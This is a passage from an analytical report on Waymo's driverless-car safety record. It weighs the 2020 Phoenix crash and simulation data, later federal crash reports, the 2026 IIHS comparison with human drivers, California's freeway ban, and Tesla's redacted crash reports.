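In Phoenix, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit the average American car, which supports what Schwall had told reporters. Waymo's stopped cars were hit at about twice the human average rate, but that figure comes from only eight events and is below the human rate in business areas. Across all the developers in California, Goodall found that self-driving cars were hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, and that stopped cars accounted for most of the difference. He concluded that when and where the cars stopped was a more plausible cause than hard braking. Waymo's cars may have had a mild version of this problem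 in Phoenix, but there were too few events to tell.

Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA adviser, later studied driverless cars from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California and found "phantom braking", or braking for no real hazard, according to Land Line. Her finding makes the concern more credible but does not show how often this happened in Phoenix in 2019.

### Can outsiders trust the simulation?

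More than half of Waymo's 47 events occurred only in its simulator, which could have produced false collisions or missed real ones. Missed collisions are the greater concern. The simulator gave each driver one fixed response, so if it modeled an alert driver who stopped just in time, it recorded no contact, even if a distracted driver would have crashed. If it missed a collision in only one of every thousand of the at least 29,000 disengagements, the number of simulated contacts would double. The true share is probably lower, since most disengagements had nothing to do with safety, but outsiders cannot estimate it.

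Schwall and colleagues suggested that a better method would give each replay a probability of contact based on a range of human responses. Waymo already used both fixed and probabilistic models internally, according to its companion paper on safety methods. It chose the fixed version for publication, citing "transparency and simplicity". Publishing both sets of results would have been more transparent, because readers could have seen how much the total depended on the choice of model.

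VentureBeat argued more broadly that, without a vetting process, Waymo had "wiggle room to underreport or misrepresent" its performance. Nothing in the release suggests that Waymo did either, and its inclusion of trivial contacts is evidence that it didn't. Waymo's invitation to other researchers was still limited. They could reclassify the events but not reconstruct them, because the paper has diagrams of only 11, not drawn to scale, and describes most of the others in groups.

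VentureBeat's complaint about missing cities and years is also partly justified. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by then, so the release covered less than a third of the total, and some of the missing places had harder weather. Waymo said it wanted data from its current cars on the roads where they ran without drivers. That makes sense for judging the Phoenix service, but it means the results do not apply to other cities.

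California's mandatory reports could not supply the missing information. VentureBeat reported that Waymo's cars there had one disengagement per 13,219 miles in the latest annual filing, while the Phoenix paper implied at least one per 210 miles. Much of the difference comes from definitions, since California counted only certain safety-related disengagements and the paper counted them all. Waymo had long called disengagements a flawed measure, and this contrast somewhat supports that view.

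### How the companion paper fills the gap

Waymo mainly responded to doubts about the mileage by saying it had never relied on mileage alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the other evidence the company used to decide whether a car was ready.

The process starts with hazard analysis. Besides the methods described in the 2017 report, Waymo used system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for dangers that arise from interactions between components, even when each one works as designed. Engineers then tested the software in thousands of simulated emergencies that required immediate braking or steering. They compared it with a simulated human whose reaction times and braking came from naturalistic data. These tests address the problem of severe crashes directly, because engineers can stage a rare emergency as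 often as they like. But Waymo kept the scenarios and measures proprietary and published no results.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) later gave some of the missing detail. The programme for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo also checked the scenarios against simulated collisions from road testing with operators, to see whether they covered the problems its cars were encountering.

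The next stage, which Waymo called simulated deployment, estimated how a given version of the software would perform without a driver in a given area. Engineers could run new software against old driving logs, which is fast, or drive with an operator on board and simulate only what followed each takeover, which is more realistic. The 47 events came from the second method. Waymo compared the estimated crash rates with human benchmarks at each level of severity, giving the most weight to the worst crashes. Webb and colleagues aimed at "a nominal safe driver's behavior" and rejected comparing the software only with drunk or distracted drivers.

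Senior executives from the safety, engineering and product teams sat on a Safety Board, which settled the most important safety questions and approved new activities. Before a launch, Waymo set performance criteria for the area and judged whether the launch would create an unreasonable risk. It then began with a small service and expanded it gradually. Engineers on call around the clock could restrict all or part of the fleet.

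This is a serious process, and it addresses the mileage problem much better than more driving in 2020 could have. But it is not a public safety case under UL 4600. Webb and colleagues describe the standard but say Waymo relies on its own combination of methods. They call the launch criteria "conservative" without stating any of them, and they do not publish the evidence the company relied on when it decided to remove its drivers. The Safety Board's members were also all Waymo executives.

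UL 4600 does not prescribe an engineering method, so Waymo's tests could have supplied the evidence for a safety case. The company may have had a fuller argument in its own files. In *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), more than two years after the Phoenix launch, it announced a paper setting out its approach to building a safety case.

### The simulated fatal crashes of March 2021

In March 2021 Waymo published *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, a study of crashes that had involved human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, from 2008 to 2017. They kept 72 that involved a suitable passenger vehicle on a road Waymo had mapped, with a speed limit of 45 mph or less. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police and other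 records without knowing the purpose of the work or that Waymo was involved.

Waymo then put its software in the place of each driver in turn, for a total of 91 simulations. It timed each one so that the vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and assumed that the other road user would do nothing to avoid the crash. Scanlon and colleagues distinguished between the initiator, whose unexpected move began the sequence, and the responder, who had to react to it:

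- As the initiator, the software avoided all 52 crashes, without any hard braking or swerving.
- As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%), 12 of them with an urgent manoeuvre.
- It made four more responder crashes less severe. In all four, another vehicle turned left across its path. In one, braking cut the speed of impact from 51 to 29 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%.
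- The remaining three were unchanged, because another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score for initiators is the least surprising result, because many of those drivers had drifted out of their lane, run a red light or failed to yield, and Waymo designed its software not to do such things. The responder results are more informative. They include all 13 conflicts that a pedestrian or cyclist began, and they suggest that left turns across the car's path remain a weakness, as did the most severe event in the October data.

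These results do not give a rate of fatal crashes. Everyone in the sample had been in a fatal crash, so the study leaves out the human drivers who met similar dangers and avoided them. Avoiding 82% of these crashes therefore does not mean being 82% safer than an average driver. Scanlon and colleagues used one reconstruction of each crash, assumed typical sensor performance, and mostly left out surrounding traffic. They also warned that the study did not cover crashes the software might cause through its own failures, which could differ from human failures.

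Waymo's publicity was less restrained. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) described the research as "intended to prove that its robot drivers are safer than humans". In Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), Trent Victor, the company's director of safety research, argued that replacing the driver could improve road safety because 94% of crashes involve human error, and that the study helped validate this belief. Victor also co-wrote the October paper, which had warned that such statistics could inflate expectations.

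## How later evidence tested the early figures, 2021 to 2026

When Krafcik left Waymo in April 2021, the company had published crash figures for only 65,000 driverless miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's Safety Impact hub, a public web page of crash data opened in 2024. The hub's crash figures need no simulation, because there was no operator to take over. People can still dispute which crashes to count and which human drivers to compare the cars with.

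### Compulsory crash reports, voluntary mileage

In 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Outsiders therefore no longer depend on companies to disclose crashes voluntarily. At first the order covered almost any physical contact, much like Waymo's voluntary count in 2020. In June 2025 the agency raised the threshold for property damage closer to the one for police reports.

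Outsiders still depend on Waymo for its mileage, which the federal crash-reporting order does not require. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city and year, while other companies publish little or nothing. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without that figure, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out, so Waymo is the only operator whose record outsiders can properly compare with human driving. Schwall and colleagues hoped in 2020 that their paper would set an example, but other companies have generally not adopted its most useful feature, a crash count published with the miles driven.

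### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

In 2023, Waymo published a paper on its first million driverless miles. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a far more informative peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, which compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and built the human benchmarks from state police records and mileage data for the same cities.

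The researchers adjusted the human benchmarks in two ways. First, they gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because driving downtown is more dangerous than driving in a quiet suburb. Second, they raised the human rate of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these crashes are not reported to police. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found that Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 96% fewer crashes at junctions and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

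Waymo uses the same method on its hub. The table gives crashes per million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The 95% figure implies about three serious crashes where average human drivers would have had 58. The number could easily have been a little higher or lower by chance, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, would be an 85% reduction. The count may also rise later, because Waymo includes a serious crash only once a police report confirms the injury, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

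The correction for unreported crashes matters less than one might expect. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%.

### The IIHS study of July 2026

The main independent test came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 977 incidents involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others, taken from federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024 after removing duplicates. They excluded about a quarter because the car was off the public road, a person was driving, or the incident did not amount to a crash, which left 736.

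They then read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the costly sensors and the company name on the side of the car. This let them apply the same definition of a crash to human drivers and automated cars. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and they counted the "maybe" cases as reportable, which worked against the automated cars. They judged 159 of the 736 crashes reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car in driverless operation.

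The human crash rate came from about 900,000 crash involvements in police records from Arizona, California and Texas, across 222 billion miles of driving in the same urban areas. The comparison excluded freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

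| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin is an exception only because of a single crash. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been well below the human rate. Over 21 million miles in the city through June 2026, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

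San Francisco's result is harder to explain. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes are reported to police, and the study's figures support this. Human drivers in San Francisco had injury crashes about as often as those in Phoenix, but only half as many police-reported crashes overall. Minor crashes in San Francisco probably go unrecorded more often, and Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reports, at $300 compared with $1,000 in California. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate, close to its results in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but this figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

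The weakest part of the method is the authors' judgement about what people would report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the final sample, or 7.4 per million miles, so counting every incident would have made the cars look worse than human drivers. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the authors had misjudged 139 of the 308 incidents they rejected, which seems very unlikely. As a check, they looked for mentions of the police in the federal reports and found them in 68% of the cases they had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

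Teoh and colleagues did their own analysis, independent of Waymo's, but they took the mileage from Waymo and relied on crash accounts that the companies wrote, nearly all of which were partly redacted. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. None of this is a reason to doubt the study's result, but a full audit would need access to Waymo's own logs.

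The authors caution that Waymo served only part of each urban area, and that San Francisco's urban area includes Oakland, where Waymo did not operate. They also note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car that beats it is not necessarily "safe". They warn against applying the results to new cities or other companies.

### Which of the 2020 findings held

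The next table compares the 2020 count with the later evidence. The numbers in brackets are the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. For the IIHS column, I calculated them from the published rates. The columns use different definitions of a crash, so the comparison with the bracketed figures matters more than the totals.

| Type of crash | 2020 paper, 6.1 million miles | IIHS, 50 million miles | Waymo hub, injury crashes, 271 million miles |
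|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 0 | 4 (27) | 2 (72) |
| Waymo car hits another from behind | 1 | 2 (22) | 88 (169), both directions |
| Another vehicle hits Waymo car from behind | 15 | 13 (22) | included above |
| Angled or at a junction | 15 | 23 (59) | 15 (404) |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 3 | 4 (7) | 16 (158) |

The absence of single-vehicle crashes in 2020 reflected how the software drives. Teoh told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) that the cars "have never run off the road into trees". By Waymo's figures, its cars had no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, while human drivers would have had 54 over the same distance.

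The lopsided pattern in rear-end crashes also held. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval runs from 65% less to 3% more, so the difference could be chance. Waymo's injury figures suggest a smaller reduction in being hit from behind. They show 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes overall. Human drivers are on the striking and struck sides equally often, so a car that almost never hit anyone from behind would have roughly half the usual number of rear-end crashes even if others hit it at the normal rate. Waymo's cars are therefore probably hit from behind in injury crashes about as often as other cars. This is some reassurance about the old complaint that their braking invites such crashes, but it doesn't suggest that they are good at preventing them.

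Waymo's cars have done much better at junctions than the early data suggested. Angled crashes were the software's main weakness in the 2020 simulations, but Waymo's largest reduction in injuries is now in these crashes. The IIHS found a smaller drop of 61%, in a count that includes milder crashes and ends 18 months earlier.

The 2020 paper reported eight airbag events in 6.1 million miles, or 1.31 per million, almost exactly Waymo's current human benchmark of 1.32 for Phoenix. Taken at face value, this means the software did about as well as human drivers on this measure. Waymo's rate in Phoenix is now 0.30, which would produce about two such events in 6.1 million miles. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Either the software improved a great deal or the 2020 simulations were too pessimistic, and the published data are not enough to tell which.

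The miles Waymo had published by 2020 were too few to establish its rate of serious injuries or how safe its cars were for pedestrians and cyclists. Even the 50 million miles in the IIHS study were too few to settle the question for pedestrians and cyclists. The IIHS found no fatal crashes among automated cars up to the end of 2024, but human drivers would have had only about one over the distance Waymo drove, so it is still unclear whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

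### Disputed benchmarks and exclusions

Waymo and the IIHS agree on the direction of the result but use very different human benchmarks. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 3.77 per million miles, and the IIHS puts it at 1.49. In San Francisco, the rates are 6.71 and 1.27. Much of the difference comes from Waymo's two adjustments and the wider area that the IIHS used.

San Francisco has a large effect on Waymo's headline figure because it accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. Without the city, the overall improvement falls from 82% to 73%. A harsher test compares Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67, which includes minor and alleged injuries, with the lower IIHS benchmark. Waymo still does 55% better. The size of the benefit is therefore fairly uncertain, but there is a benefit with either benchmark.

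Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked. It does so because police databases do not count such vehicles either, which is a sound reason. But the rule hides any case in which a Waymo car's odd manoeuvre made two other vehicles collide. Waymo publishes the federal report numbers behind its figures, so researchers can look for such cases if somebody reported them.

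The injury figures on Waymo's hub include crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Only the hub's chart of very low-speed impacts omits them. In the notes to its podcast episode *Autonomously Unsafe* (2026), the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, mentions critics who go too far by saying that Waymo's statistics exclude these crashes.

A better objection is that nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count had nobody on board, so fewer people were there to be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Kusano and colleagues regard having fewer people at risk as a public benefit, but Teoh and colleagues reply that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel it. Empty cars cannot explain most of the improvement, because airbag deployments fell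 by the same 82% and depend much less on who is in the car.

Insurance claims could help settle these disputes, because they capture some crashes that drivers never report to the police. Quartz noted that Waymo has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and Waymo has published a comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Few outsiders can repeat that work, because insurers' data are much harder to obtain than police records.

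### Freeways and harms without a crash

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get round a Highway Patrol traffic break. A spokesman called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. The new ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

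Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. Waymo also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

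The ban does not contradict the crash data, because neither the IIHS study nor Waymo's benchmarks cover freeways. But it shows that crash rates can miss a repeated mistake. Three cars made the same one at the same place, as cars running the same software might be expected to do, and it would not have appeared in a crash count until one of them hit a worker.

In March 2026 a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. According to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), such delays rarely appear in the federal data. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. They want companies to consider the safety of riders and bystanders as well as the driving.

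Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, had argued in July that regulators should judge the technology on data from millions of miles rather than a single viral video, Smart Cities Dive reported. That is good advice about crash rates, but it is less helpful for hazards that nobody counts, where individual incidents are the only evidence.

### Krafcik after Waymo, and Tesla's crash reports

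Krafcik has remained a public critic of Tesla, but his reported remarks concern its technology and its claims to have launched a driverless service rather than its withholding of crash data. Before Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025, he said that additional sensors cost little over a robotaxi's life and brought "massive quantifiable safety benefits", according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. That August he said he was "still waiting" for Tesla to launch a robotaxi, according to Electrek's *Waymo founder* (2025). In January 2026 he said its camera-only system had a "bad case of myopia", according to Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* (2026).

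He would have had grounds to do so. Tesla asked NHTSA to redact the written account in each of its crash reports, arguing that it would "suffer financial harm" if the information became public. Electrek found that Waymo, Zoox and other operators supplied detailed accounts.

In October 2025 Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive and one of Krafcik's successors, called for more openness. When an interviewer asked which companies were making roads safer, she said she did not know, "because they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets" (O'Kane, 2025, *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says*). Waymo gains commercially from that argument because its own figures are good, but the IIHS made much the same complaint about missing mileage.

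Tesla's accounts of the crashes have since become public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that, according to these accounts, a remote operator was driving the car in at least two crashes. In one, the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence.
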